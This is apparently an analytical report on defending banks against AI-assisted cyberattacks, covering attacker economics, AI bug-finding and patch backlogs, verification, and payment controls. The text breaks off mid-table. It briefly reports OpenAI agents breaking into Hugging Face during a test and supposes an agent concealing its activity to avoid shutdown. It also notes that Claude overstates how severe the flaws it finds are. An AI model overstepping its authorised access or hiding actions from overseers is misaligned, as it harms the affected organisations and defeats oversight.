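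The rule also requires an alarm that can detect an intruder before the vault door is open. An alarm inside the vault cannot do this, so *D* is at least as long as *P* and the rule cannot be met, however thick the door is.

The table applies the rule to a TL-30 door, assuming that a working alarm detects the attack after 2 minutes and that someone needs 3 minutes to check it and call the police. The travel times come from the British raids, where the police were 4.6 minutes away on average and 22 at most.

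| Case | *D* (minutes) | *R* (minutes) | *D* + *R* | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average branch | 2 | 7.6 | 9.6 | Police arrive 20.4 minutes before the door fails |
| Most remote branch | 2 | 25 | 27 | Police arrive 3 minutes before the door fails |
| Average branch, alarm disabled, guard passes after an hour | 60 | 7.6 | 67.6 | Burglars have 37.6 minutes inside |

In the third case, even a door that took 60 minutes to break through would fail, while repairing the alarm would solve the problem without replacing the existing door. Delay and detection are therefore poor substitutes for each other.

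### What carries over to a network

In a network, *P* is the time an intruder needs to get from the first machine to something valuable, *D* is the time before anyone notices, and *R* is the time it takes to cut the intruder off. Segmentation lengthens *P*, and good monitoring shortens *D*. Real security teams may still not be fast enough, since the South Korean banks took between 15 and 68 hours to detect their intruders.

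Banks can also limit how much a thief gets from a software break-in, as they do with a robbery. A cap on daily payments limits the loss in the same way as the teller's cash machine, and a bank that stores less customer data has less for a thief to copy. The RSA Conference, a security industry event, gives the example of the American retailer Target, whose attackers took tens of millions of card numbers and other customer data. If Target had stopped them before the download, it would still have had to clean its systems but would have avoided more than $150 million in legal settlements and other damage.

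The time-delay safe may be the most useful model for a bank's payment systems. A manager held at gunpoint cannot open it early because he can't override the timer. Similarly, a compulsory wait before a new payee can receive a large sum would keep an intruder with stolen administrator credentials from moving the money immediately, provided that those credentials don't control the wait. An AI agent couldn't shorten it by being clever or fast. The bank would still need someone to check the payment during the wait, and honest customers would have to wait too.

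Nobody can rate a network as reliably as a safe. IT World Canada quotes Schwartau arguing that nobody can fully trust protection because its value is unknown. He therefore advises defenders to speed up detection and reaction, which they can measure. AISI's Zero Energy test resembles a safe rating, since skilled attackers were timed working on a known design. But GPT-6.2 Astra took little more than a third as long as GPT-6 Astra, and a new drill doesn't normally lower a safe's rating that much.

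### What does not carry over

A robber has to be in the building, where staff can see him and police can surround him, while someone attacking over a network may be in a country that won't arrest him. Defenders can end an attempt by disconnecting the machine he is using, but he can then try again. Convicted bank robbers in Britain got just under three years in prison on average, according to the three economists, and could not rob banks while they were there.

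Distance also makes it harder to identify the attacker. American police cleared 47.4% of violent crimes in 2025, mostly by making an arrest, but only 17.4% of property crimes, according to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). This is probably partly because the victim of a violent crime usually sees the offender. Investigators of an intrusion may have an internet address and recognize some of the attacker's tools, but this evidence can point to a group without identifying anyone a court could convict.

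A gang can raid only one branch at a time, but automated attackers can try hundreds of organisations at once, as the ConnectWise attackers did. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% for 100 attempts and 99% for 500.

Attempts on banks that share software aren't independent. When a method works on one bank, the attacker can copy it with almost no effort and use it on every other bank with the same flaw, whereas a gang that has learned to open one kind of vault still has to take its tools to each one. Copying also helps the defenders, since one patch can protect all those banks, but each bank has to install it before it is attacked.

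Unknown flaws are the worst problem for the rule of time. Locks have hidden defects too, but someone with the drawings of a steel door can find most of its weaknesses. A bank runs a vast amount of software that nobody has fully examined. An unknown flaw, called a zero-day, can cut a barrier's *P* from months to minutes without any visible change, so the bank will go on calculating with the old figure.

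### The sums for a robber and for a remote attacker

Economists usually assume that a criminal attacks if he expects to gain more than he loses. Let *s* be his chance of success, *H* the amount he takes if he succeeds, *a* his chance of arrest, *L* what an arrest costs him and *C* the cost of trying. If an arrest also means giving back the money, then

expected gain = *s* × *H* × (1 − *a*) − *a* × *L* − *C*.

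Reilly, Rickman and Witt used a similar formula to calculate the penalty that would make the average raid pointless, and got £33,545. But they multiplied the average haul by the chance of success, even though the average already included failed raids. Without this double counting, the penalty is about £50,800.

The robbery study compares its figure of £33,545 with three years of minimum-wage earnings, so that figure can serve as a rough value for what a robber loses in prison. It leaves out the other harms of prison. The robber's figures in the table come from the same study, except for the assumption that a raid costs nothing to prepare. All the figures for the remote attacker are assumptions.

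| | Robber | Remote attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of success | 66% | 1% |
| Haul per success, for one person | £19,200 | £200,000 |
| Chance of arrest per attempt | 20% | 0.1% |
| Cost of an arrest to the offender | £33,500 | £100,000 |
| Cost of trying | £0 | £500 |
| Expected gain per attempt | About £3,500 | About £1,400 |

The attacker's 1% chance of success is lower than the 5% to 7% of targets that ARTEX users are known to have compromised, because breaking in is easier than getting money out. His haul is what he keeps after banks recall what they can, and is of the same order as the average unrecovered loss of $206,000 in the five thefts that Florêncio and Herley cite. The £500 covers computing, which cost $168 a run with AISI's fastest model, and leaves something for servers and a way in. The chance of arrest is a guess.

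On these numbers, the robber earns more per attempt on average, but he can't make many attempts. Four raids give him an expected £14,000 and a 59% chance of arrest. The attacker can make 100 attempts and expect about £140,000, with less than a 10% chance of arrest.

The robbery's expected gain would disappear if the chance of arrest rose only slightly, from 20% to about 27.5%. American police identify about half of all bank robbers. A security screen would also make the robbery unprofitable, because it roughly halves the chance of success and turns the expected gain into a loss of about £1,500.

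To make the remote attack unprofitable, the chance of arrest would have to rise about fifteenfold, to 1.5% per attempt. Much smaller changes in other factors would also be enough, such as the chance of success falling from 1% to 0.3%, the attacker keeping £60,000 instead of £200,000, or each attempt costing him £1,900. Halving both the chance of success and the amount he keeps would make the attack lose money, although neither change would do so alone. A bank that can't hope to get its attackers arrested can therefore still make attacks unprofitable by combining several mediocre defences.

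A few thefts are far larger than these averages. The largest British raid took £425,610, about 21 times the average, and the Bangladesh thieves got away with $81 million. An attacker who could keep £5 million from one success would make a profit even if only 1 attempt in 8,000 worked. A firm limit on the largest possible loss is therefore worth more than you would expect from a typical year's losses. Poor returns would not discourage a state that wants to spy on a bank or a saboteur who wants to close it, because neither is trying to make a profit.

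### Can anyone deter an AI agent?

Deterrence works only if whoever decides to attack knows about the penalty, dislikes it and thinks he might face it. A criminal who runs an AI agent can meet those conditions as well as a robber can, if police can reach him. South Korean police arrested seven suspected members of one gang that used ARTEX. A hacker who works for his own government has much less to fear.

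The agent itself has no wages to lose and cannot go to prison. Its developer can close the account it runs on, but the operator may open another or switch to an open-weight model. Locking up a robber protects banks even if the threat of prison didn't deter him, but nothing equivalent can be done to a model that thousands of people have copied.

An agent may still respond to the odds of success. *FBI Data Illustrates Criminal Commonalities in Bank Robberies*, in Security Management, quotes Adam Hoogland of the FBI as saying that bank robbers take "the easiest path possible to get the money". The agent that Unit 42 studied similarly ranked software products and picked its own target. Such an agent might skip a well-defended bank without fearing anything, but it would probably then attack someone else. If an attempt costs only £500, its operator may tell it to try the well-defended bank anyway.

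In theory, an agent might avoid causing a shutdown if it expects one to end its task. But it would have the same reason to hide what it is doing. Alarms had no consequences for the models in AISI's earlier ranges, so those results can't show which an agent would choose, and a bank would be unwise to rely on the threat of a shutdown to deter one.

Threatening attackers with punishment doesn't help when nobody meant to attack. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be taking a test. The law can then influence only the people who build and run the agents, by making them pay for damage that better precautions would have prevented. That may work better than threatening criminals abroad, because AI developers are easy to find and have a lot to lose.

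## Can the software be freed of the flaws that let attackers in?

Most of the software a bank depends on will probably keep exploitable flaws for years. AI has made flaws much easier to find, but people still repair them slowly and programmers keep adding new ones. Programmers can build software in ways that rule out whole kinds of flaw. This works for new code and for small, critical programs, but nobody has done it for anything as large as a bank's systems.

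### How AI finds a flaw and confirms it

Programmers have long searched for flaws by reading code and by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to see whether it crashes. An AI model can now do much of the reading. It infers what a piece of code is supposed to do, looks for an assumption that might not hold, and tests that assumption.

A model working alone raises many false alarms, so developers add checks. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Microsoft's MDASH system uses more than 100 specialised agents. Some scan the code for weaknesses, and others debate whether each suspected weakness is real. The system then removes duplicates and, where possible, builds an input that triggers the flaw. An input that crashes the program is evidence that anyone can check without trusting the model.

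The US defence research agency DARPA tested whether software could do the repairs as well. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that worked without human help on open-source programs, whose code anyone can read. The organisers had planted flaws in these programs. The systems found 54 of them, more than three quarters of the total, compared with 37% in the semi-final a year earlier, and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 repairs for those. Each task cost about $152 on average. Several members of the winning team later joined the Microsoft group behind MDASH, according to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026).

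A logic bug makes a program break one of its own rules, for example by accepting a forged certificate, but the program doesn't crash and otherwise runs normally. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment with 21 known logic bugs. Researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the unrepaired code and counted a bug as found if the model produced an input that the repaired and unrepaired versions handled differently. The model found 11 of the 21 when it read the code as an agent, while fuzzing with the model's help found none.

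Newer models did better at the code-reading task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Part of the improvement may come from memory, because the newer models could recall most of the bugs disclosed before 2025. But of the nine bugs that no model recognised, Mythos 5.2 found five and Sonnet 4.5 found none.

### Repairs lag far behind

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 so that selected organisations could use Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. By 22 May the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and banks run it directly and inside products they buy.

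In April, Anthropic said that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found had no patch. The table shows what has happened to the open-source findings since. The May figures come from Anthropic's update and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which reproduces the company's public count. The November figures come from Anthropic's own dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

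| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Between those dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and released about three patches a day. In November, 4,458 reported flaws still had no patch. At the same pace, maintainers would need almost four years to patch them, even if Anthropic reported no more.

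Many of those reports may not need a patch, though. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without that check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and had examined 34 by early November. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were real but minor.

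Claude also overstates how serious the flaws it finds are. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The headline count of 10,000 serious flaws could shrink by a similar proportion, but outsiders can't check because most of those flaws are in the partners' own products.

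Outsiders have trouble checking even the repairs. In November, Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, could find only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, about a third of the number on the dashboard. Anthropic may still be withholding details of some of the missing flaws to give users time to install patches. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the data "fishy" and objected that the company was asking people to trust it. There is little doubt that repairs are slow, however, because Anthropic's own numbers show it, even though this reflects badly on the company.

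Organisations repair faster when they own the code. In three weeks, business customers used another Anthropic tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own software. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (quoted in Birchtree, *AI thinks different*). Outsiders can also get flaws fixed if they do enough of the work themselves. Microsoft researchers sent 59 reports to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and the project has accepted 38 fixes (Zhang, 2026, *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*).

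Even a large company can fall behind on fixing bugs in its own products. In April, Mythos Preview found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that a Microsoft manager called the effort to keep up "a mad dash".

AI can write repairs too, but someone has to check that they don't break anything. Canonical, which develops the Ubuntu version of Linux, now lets paying customers install AI-written security patches before its engineers have finished reviewing them, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Customers get the patches sooner but have to do more of the testing themselves.

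### Why banks can't install every patch at once

A patch protects a bank only after the bank installs it. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on the US government's list of flaws that attackers have already used. Crisanto and colleagues write that in many incidents, unpatched software is now the main way attackers get in.

Publishing a patch can also help attackers, who can compare the program's old and new versions to find the flaw. Google found at least one group whose AI agent turns new patches into working attacks without human help. The bank then has to finish testing the patch before an attacker can build an attack from it.

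Banks still have good reason to test updates before installing them. On 12 and 13 November 2026, Microsoft 365, which many companies use for email and meetings, failed for about 80% of its customers. Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) traces the failure to a July update with a bug that appeared only under heavier use than Microsoft had tested. Updates are riskiest in old core banking systems, because few employees may still know how the parts depend on each other.

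A bank can treat some flaws as more urgent than others, because few are known to be exploited. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), about 95,000 new vulnerabilities entered the public CVE catalogue between January and mid-November, and only around 200 of them, or 0.2%, were added to the US list of exploited vulnerabilities. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counted 4.7 times as many Microsoft flaws by the end of November as in 2025, but Microsoft had marked only 21 as exploited, compared with 23 in 2025.

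These counts leave out attacks that nobody has noticed. A bank also can't use them to predict which flaw attackers will use next. A suspected Chinese espionage group exploited a zero-day in VMware vCenter, which companies use to manage their servers, for more than two months before a patch existed. A bank using vCenter would have been vulnerable during that time even if it had installed every patch on the day it came out.

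### Do flaws run out?

If a program has only a few flaws, a thorough search could eventually remove them all. In a 2014 speech, the American security researcher Dan Geer asked whether flaws are sparse or dense. Each repair noticeably reduces what is left for attackers if flaws are sparse, but if they are dense, it makes almost no difference and the effort of finding the flaw is wasted.

Schneier discussed the same question that year in terms of rival governments. If flaws are plentiful, as he thought, America and China will mostly find different ones, so fixing the flaws America finds would do little to stop Chinese hackers.

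Suppose an attacker knows five of a program's flaws, picked at random from all those it had at the start of the year. Defenders then search the program and fix some of the flaws they find. The attacker can still get in if any of his five remains unfixed.

| Flaws at the start | Flaws found | Flaws fixed | Share left | Chance the attacker can still get in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 10% | 42% |
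| 10,000 | 90 | 90 | 99.1% | Almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 10% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,080 | 89.2% | Almost 100% |

Finding and fixing 90 flaws more than halves the attacker's chances in the small program but makes no useful difference in the large one. Defenders who can search 100 times as fast, however, get almost the same protection in both. Protection depends on the share of flaws removed, so faster searching can make even a program dense with flaws safer. If defenders fix only 12% of the flaws they find, about the share of Glasswing's reports that had led to a patch by November, nearly all the benefit disappears (last row).

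Older evidence suggested that flaws were plentiful. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits. They estimated that other people discovered only about 5.7% of the underlying flaws within a year. If flaws had been scarce, searchers would have found the same ones more often.

In April 2026, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argued that Firefox's flaws are finite and that defenders can now hope to find them all. Aldasoro and colleagues show that Firefox's monthly security fixes rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They leave open whether the pace will fall again as the bugs run out.

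Mozilla's own experience is a reason for caution. Earlier in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Mythos Preview then helped Mozilla find and fix 271 in a single version, Firefox 150. A search may therefore find few flaws mainly because of the searcher's limits, and a better model could find more.

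The rate at which flaws are being found does not yet show whether software can be freed of them. Microsoft fixed an average of about 100 flaws a month in 2025. It fixed 622 in July 2026 (Fadilpašić, *Microsoft just released its biggest Patch Tuesday ever*, 2026) and, according to Hackaday, nearly 1,000 in September and more than 1,400 in October. November's total fell to nearly 1,100, but one lower month does not establish a trend. David Weston, a Microsoft vice-president for AI security, said he did not expect the surge to end soon (ynet, *מפעלי תקיפה" במקום האקרים*). Google fixed 229 flaws in its Chrome browser on 1 December alone (PCQuest, *Chrome patches 229 security flaws*, 2026).

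Firefox version 160 fixed almost 100 catalogued flaws in November, but one catalogue entry can cover several bugs, so that figure isn't comparable with the 271 and doesn't show that fewer bugs were fixed. Microsoft's totals could keep rising even while the flaws in each product run out, if the company searches a new product each month. Better evidence would come from searching the same program repeatedly with the same model and publishing how many flaws each search found.

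The overlap between independent searches also helps estimate how many flaws a program has. If two people each find 100 flaws and 50 are the same, a standard estimate of the total is 100 × 100 / 50, or 200. If only one is the same, the estimate is 10,000. In Anthropic's logic-bug experiment, the models found 316 bugs that the researchers weren't looking for, and maintainers had already fixed or known about 189 (60%) of them. That would suggest that maintainers had found more than half of all the bugs. That estimate is probably too high, because everyone tends to find the easy bugs first, and the researchers were using old versions of the software.

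Other evidence suggests more overlap than RAND found. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, report several cases in which AI found a bug and a different researcher then found it independently. VulnCheck describes a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that the company AISLE reported and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

The more often defenders and attackers find the same flaws, the more valuable each repair is, because the flaw is more likely to be one that an attacker has found or will soon find. Slow repair also becomes more dangerous, since attackers with similar models will tend to find flaws that are still waiting for a patch.

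Flaws also won't run out while programmers keep adding them. Suppose that each month they add 50 flaws and remove a tenth of the existing ones. The total will settle at 500, because a tenth of 500 is 50. If they remove half instead, it will settle at 100. AI may increase both additions and removals. Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026) cites a study by the monitoring company New Relic in which AI-written code caused nearly twice as many critical problems once in use as code that engineers had written and reviewed. Those problems include ordinary failures as well as security flaws, but the study is a reason not to expect AI-written software to be safer by default.

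Mozilla's hope is reasonable for a single program whose owner keeps searching for flaws and fixing them. For software as a whole, the evidence up to early December 2026 shows far more flaws than people can currently repair. For a bank, this has much the same effect as an endless supply of flaws.

### Languages that prevent memory errors

Choosing a different programming language can prevent some flaws. In C and C++, the programmer has to make sure the program never writes past the end of the memory it has reserved or uses memory it has already released. A mistake can let an attacker overwrite other data and sometimes take control of the program. Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, Java and Go, prevent most of these errors, either by rejecting the faulty code before it runs or by stopping the program.

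Microsoft and Google have each estimated that memory errors caused about 70% of the serious flaws in large products written mainly in C and C++. On Anthropic's dashboard, 65 of the 95 public CVE records (68%) describe memory errors. That sample may overstate their share, because memory errors often cause a crash, which makes them easier to confirm than logic bugs.

Google's experience with Android suggests that a company can benefit from memory-safe languages without rewriting its old code. From about 2019, Google wrote more and more of Android's new code in these languages. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 and less than 20% in 2025. Most such errors are in recently written code, because people gradually find and fix the ones in older code. Google mainly reduced the number of new flaws it added.

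The remaining third of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard include ones that let attackers log in without a password, forge certificates or make a database run their commands. A memory-safe language prevents none of these. It also would not have stopped the Indian attackers who changed approval records and then sent payments through the normal process.

Memory-safe programs also depend on other software that may not be safe. In November 2026, researchers revealed Java4Shell, a memory error in the software that runs programs written in Java, a language popular with banks. The error was in hand-written machine code that Java uses for speed on certain processors. According to Hackaday, tools that check a program's libraries won't find the flaw, and a company has to replace every copy it has of the software that runs Java. Anthropic's researchers also found a logic bug in the compiler that turns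 Rust code into a working program.

### Proving that a program is correct

Formal verification proves that a program meets its specification on every input, whereas testing checks only some inputs. A computer checks every step of the proof.

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. In 2009, researchers in Australia finished proving that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code matched its specification. The proof also ruled out many common errors, including writing past the end of reserved memory. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools.

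Verifying seL4 took about one person-year per 435 lines of code. At the same rate, a banking system of 10 million lines would take about 23,000 person-years. The effort may not grow in proportion to size, and seL4 was unusually difficult, but this estimate explains why engineers have mostly verified small programs.

In its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), DARPA tested how much protection a small verified core could give. Engineers rebuilt the software of Boeing's unmanned Little Bird helicopter, using seL4 to separate its functions. In 2015, DARPA gave a team of professional hackers six weeks and access to the software that ran the camera. The hackers could disrupt the camera but could not get from there to the flight controls. Most of the helicopter's software had not been proven correct, so the test showed that a proven barrier can contain an attacker who already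 controls an unproven part. But this was one test by one team, years before AI could search for flaws as well as it can now.

AI could make proofs much less work to write. The proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so nobody has to judge whether the AI's argument is right, as someone must with most other AI-written code. In 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave AI models thousands of small programming tasks, each with a formal specification, and asked for code with a proof that it met the specification. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, but only 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean, where more of the proof has to be spelled out. Models have improved a great deal since then, so those figures are probably low for late 2026, but small tasks with finished specifications are much easier than verifying a bank's software.

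In early 2026, AI agents wrote a version of zlib, a widely used program for compressing data, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. Kiran Gopinathan, a programming researcher, then had AI test it with about 100 million inputs. He found no memory errors in the verified code, but he did find one in the software that runs Lean programs, as well as a way to crash an unverified file-reading component.

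A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may not rule out every attack. Suppose a bank proves that its payment program never releases a large payment without two recorded approvals. An intruder who forges both approvals can still get a payment released without the program violating its specification. To prevent this, the bank would have to specify how a genuine approval differs from a forged one, which is much harder to express in mathematics.

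Proofs also assume that the hardware works as described. The original seL4 proof also assumed that the compiler and some low-level code were correct, though later work extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors. In 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in common processors that could let one program read another's secrets even if both programs were correct.

Most proofs also don't cover configuration or people. The misconfigured router in AISI's Zero Energy test would have let the models reach protected services even if every program on the network had been perfect. A login bought from an employee, as in the Brazilian payment theft, could also let an attacker in without any software flaw. It makes sense for a bank to prove the correctness of small programs that everything else depends on, such as the one that decides whether to sign a payment. Proving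 more than that would probably cost more than it is worth until AI makes specifications easier to write and check.

### Who gains more from cheap searching?

Aldasoro and colleagues think the costs favour attackers. Because an attacker needs only one way in, a tool that makes searching for flaws cheaper for both sides could still help attackers more than defenders.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued the opposite in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Defenders can search for flaws before they release a program, and they have full access to its code. Earlier tools for finding bugs automatically also alarmed people, but on the whole they have helped defenders.

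Anthropic's logic-bug experiment supports Narayanan and Kapoor on one point. When the researchers told Claude Mythos 5 which rule the code had to obey, it found 20 of the 21 bugs by reading the code, up from 11 without the rule. When it instead tried to argue that the code was correct, the rule raised its total from eight to all 21. Maintainers often know rules that an outsider has to guess, and in this experiment that knowledge helped as much as several generations of model improvement. The maintainers' advantage may be smaller in practice, because the researchers supplied exactly the rule that mattered.

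Full access gives defenders less of an advantage with open-source software, since attackers can read the code too. The defender with full access is also usually the software's maker, not the bank. A bank buys most of its software and often can't see or change the code. It benefits from the maker's search only after the maker releases a patch and the bank installs it. Until then, an attacker can study the flaw or the patch.

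It is also true that an attacker needs only one way in, but the chance of finding one depends on how many there are. Suppose a bank has 1,000 systems that outsiders can reach, and each has a 0.5% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can use today. If these chances are independent, the attacker has a 99% chance of finding at least one flaw. If faster patching reduces each system's chance to 0.05%, the attacker still has a 39% chance. If the bank also takes 900 of the systems off the internet, that falls to about 5%. The attackers in South Korea got in through secondary systems for staff and contractors, which suggests that many banks have exposed systems they could do without.

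In the near term, easier searching for flaws probably favours attackers wherever repair is slow. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that attackers could outpace defenders during the transition, and notes that the best results from AI-assisted defence still come mostly from controlled tests and pilots. Anthropic expects a dangerous period followed by much safer software, but it sells the tools that would make the software safer. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the company will steadily shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

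The balance could shift towards defenders within a few years for software whose makers check it for flaws before every release and patch it within days. That shift is least likely for abandoned open-source components and core systems that people are afraid to change. A bank choosing a supplier may learn more from how quickly the supplier fixes flaws than from how many it has reported, since a long list may only mean that the supplier has looked harder.

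## Which barriers hold when an attacker is already inside?

A barrier is most likely to hold if it doesn't depend on computers or accounts that the intruder already controls. A bank can require two approvals for every large payment, but if one administrator can edit both approvals, so can an intruder with that administrator's account. A check at another bank, or on equipment with different administrators, may still stop the payment.

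Banks will run flawed software for years, so they have to expect some break-ins. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a conference in October 2026 that it was "not enough now to assume that the cyber attackers won't get through", according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026).

### Closing routes through the network

The cheapest barrier is to disconnect systems that don't need the internet. Peter Haigh of the NCSC recommended this after the Zero Energy test, Infosecurity Magazine reports. He advised organisations to put their other systems behind an identity service or a virtual private network, either of which checks users before letting them in. Organisations can't do this for systems they have forgotten, so he also wants every connected system to have a known owner. A virtual private network's login server must also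 be reachable from the internet, and a flaw in it can let an attacker through.

Banks can also restrict outgoing connections. An intruder needs a connection to send commands and copy out data. An AI agent also needs one to reach its model, because a frontier model is far too large to run on an office laptop. A payment server that can contact only a few other machines is harder to control from outside, though an intruder may be able to relay commands through one of those machines.

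Segmentation works similarly inside the network. Firewalls between its parts allow only the connections on an approved list, so a payment gateway might accept connections from the core banking system but none from office laptops. An attacker may still be able to use any approved connection, and the list tends to grow as staff ask for exceptions. Separation also slows the bank's own work. According to PYMNTS, ING's technology chief, Daniele Tonella, acknowledged that separating systems to make attacks harder could delay new features.

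The RangeBench tests show roughly how much an extra layer helps when it contains a flaw. Every layer had a publicly known vulnerability, and the agents knew where it was. The best model got through each further layer in about 87% of the runs that reached it, and the weakest in about 73%. At the best model's rate, it would take five more layers to halve the attacker's chances. In DARPA's helicopter test, a single mathematically verified barrier held against professional hackers for six weeks. A bank probably gains more from making a few barriers sound than from adding many weak ones.

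Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access their work requires. It limits what an intruder can do with a stolen account. Narrower permissions for ConnectWise's backup application, for example, would have given the attackers less access. In practice, employees keep their old access when they change jobs, and somebody always needs enough access to repair the system.

Many older networks also trust any request that comes from inside. British guidance from May 2026, summarised in Heaton's *What NCSC said this month*, rejects this approach because a user's location is no longer useful evidence of who they are or what they should be allowed to do. Under the alternative, zero trust, the bank checks the user, the device and the permission separately for each service. An intruder on one laptop then gains little from being on the network, but can still do whatever that laptop's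 user can do.

### Passkeys and administrators' machines

A passkey replaces the password with a secret key on the user's phone, computer or security key. The website sends fresh data, the device signs it, and the website checks the signature. The secret never leaves the user's control, and the signature works only for the real website's address, so a fake login page collects nothing an attacker can use.

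The evidence for this barrier is unusually good. In a 2019 study, Google found that codes sent by text message stopped 76% of targeted account takeover attempts, while physical security keys, which work on the same principle as passkeys, stopped all of them. In 2022, employees of two American technology companies, Twilio and Cloudflare, received similar deceptive messages, and some at each company typed their passwords into a fake page. The attackers got into Twilio's systems but not Cloudflare's, because Cloudflare also required a physical key.

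Passkeys help less against an intruder who already controls the user's computer, because the intruder can wait for the user to log in and then take over the session. The intruder may also persuade a help desk to replace a passkey by pretending it was lost. Many services don't yet accept passkeys.

Administrators need extra protection because their accounts can undo most other barriers. A bank can give them a separate machine for administrative work, with no email or web browsing. An attacker who compromises an administrator's everyday laptop then finds no administrative credentials on it. This protection fails if the administrator uses the administrative account on an ordinary machine, or if the attacker can attack the directory directly.

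Zero Energy had several of these barriers, including separate directory domains and a dedicated administrators' machine. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through them, so their failure doesn't show that they are useless. But AISI tested one fixed combination of defences, so the results can't show how much each defence contributed.

The network's outer divisions were not fairly tested. Zorz explains that the misconfigured router let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network. This is evidence against trusting a connection because of its apparent origin, but much weaker evidence against segmentation with correctly configured equipment. Passkeys for staff would probably not have changed the result, because the models were looking for the stored password of a built-in administrator account.

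The models got past the separation between ordinary users and administrators in the research domain. A bank should therefore not assume that separate domains and a special workstation will stop the newest models if nobody is watching.

### Why a protected key can sign a false order

A hardware security module stops an intruder from copying the key that signs the bank's payments and using it elsewhere. But the module normally checks only that a request comes from an authorised system. If the gateway sends it a customer's order for $5,000 and an intruder's order for $50 million, the module signs both. Both orders are in the correct format and come from the same machine with the same credentials, and the module has no information about what the customer wanted.

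A module still makes the theft easier to stop, because the intruder can't sign anything else once the bank disconnects the gateway. The bank can also program the module to require separate approvals. Two employees could each use a device with its own key to sign the amount and the payee. The module would sign the payment only if both approvals matched it, so control of the gateway would no longer be enough to get a fraudulent payment signed.

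This arrangement also has weaknesses. Someone has to set the module's rules, and the gateway's administrators shouldn't be able to change them. The approvers must see the real order, which the staff at Bybit did not.

### One false order for $50 million

Suppose an intruder controls a bank's office network and wants to send $50 million of the bank's own money from one account to a company abroad. The bank limits payments from that account to $5 million each and $20 million per day.

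The company is a new payee, so the bank makes it wait 24 hours before it can receive anything. During the wait, an employee phones the company on a number the bank found independently. The intruder might avoid both steps by changing the account number of an existing supplier, so the bank has to treat a changed account number as a new payee.

The intruder then has to split the order into ten payments over three days. He can take at most $20 million on the first day, and the bank may discover the theft before the second day. Such low limits wouldn't work for a large bank's main account, which may routinely send payments of more than $50 million. The bank can set lower limits for particular accounts and payees, but urgent payments will need exceptions, and the intruder may try to get one.

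Dual control stops an intruder who has only one of the two employees' accounts, but not one who has both or can change the approval record.

The two employees also have to enter a code from a separate device that displays the amount and the payee. The device calculates the code from both, so a code for a $5 million payment to a supplier won't work for a $5 million payment to the intruder's company. European rules have required such codes for most online payments by customers since 2019, and a bank can use the same method for its own staff. The method fails if the employees approve the payment without reading the display or believe the false payment is genuine.

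If the order passes these checks, the gateway gets it signed and sends it over Swift. A correspondent bank then checks that the sender has enough money, screens the payee against sanctions lists, and may look for unusual payments. Most of the Bangladesh Bank orders failed after leaving the victim's systems.

The table shows which checks an intruder could defeat with the account of the payment system's administrator.

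| Check | How the false order could pass | Is the administrator's account enough? |
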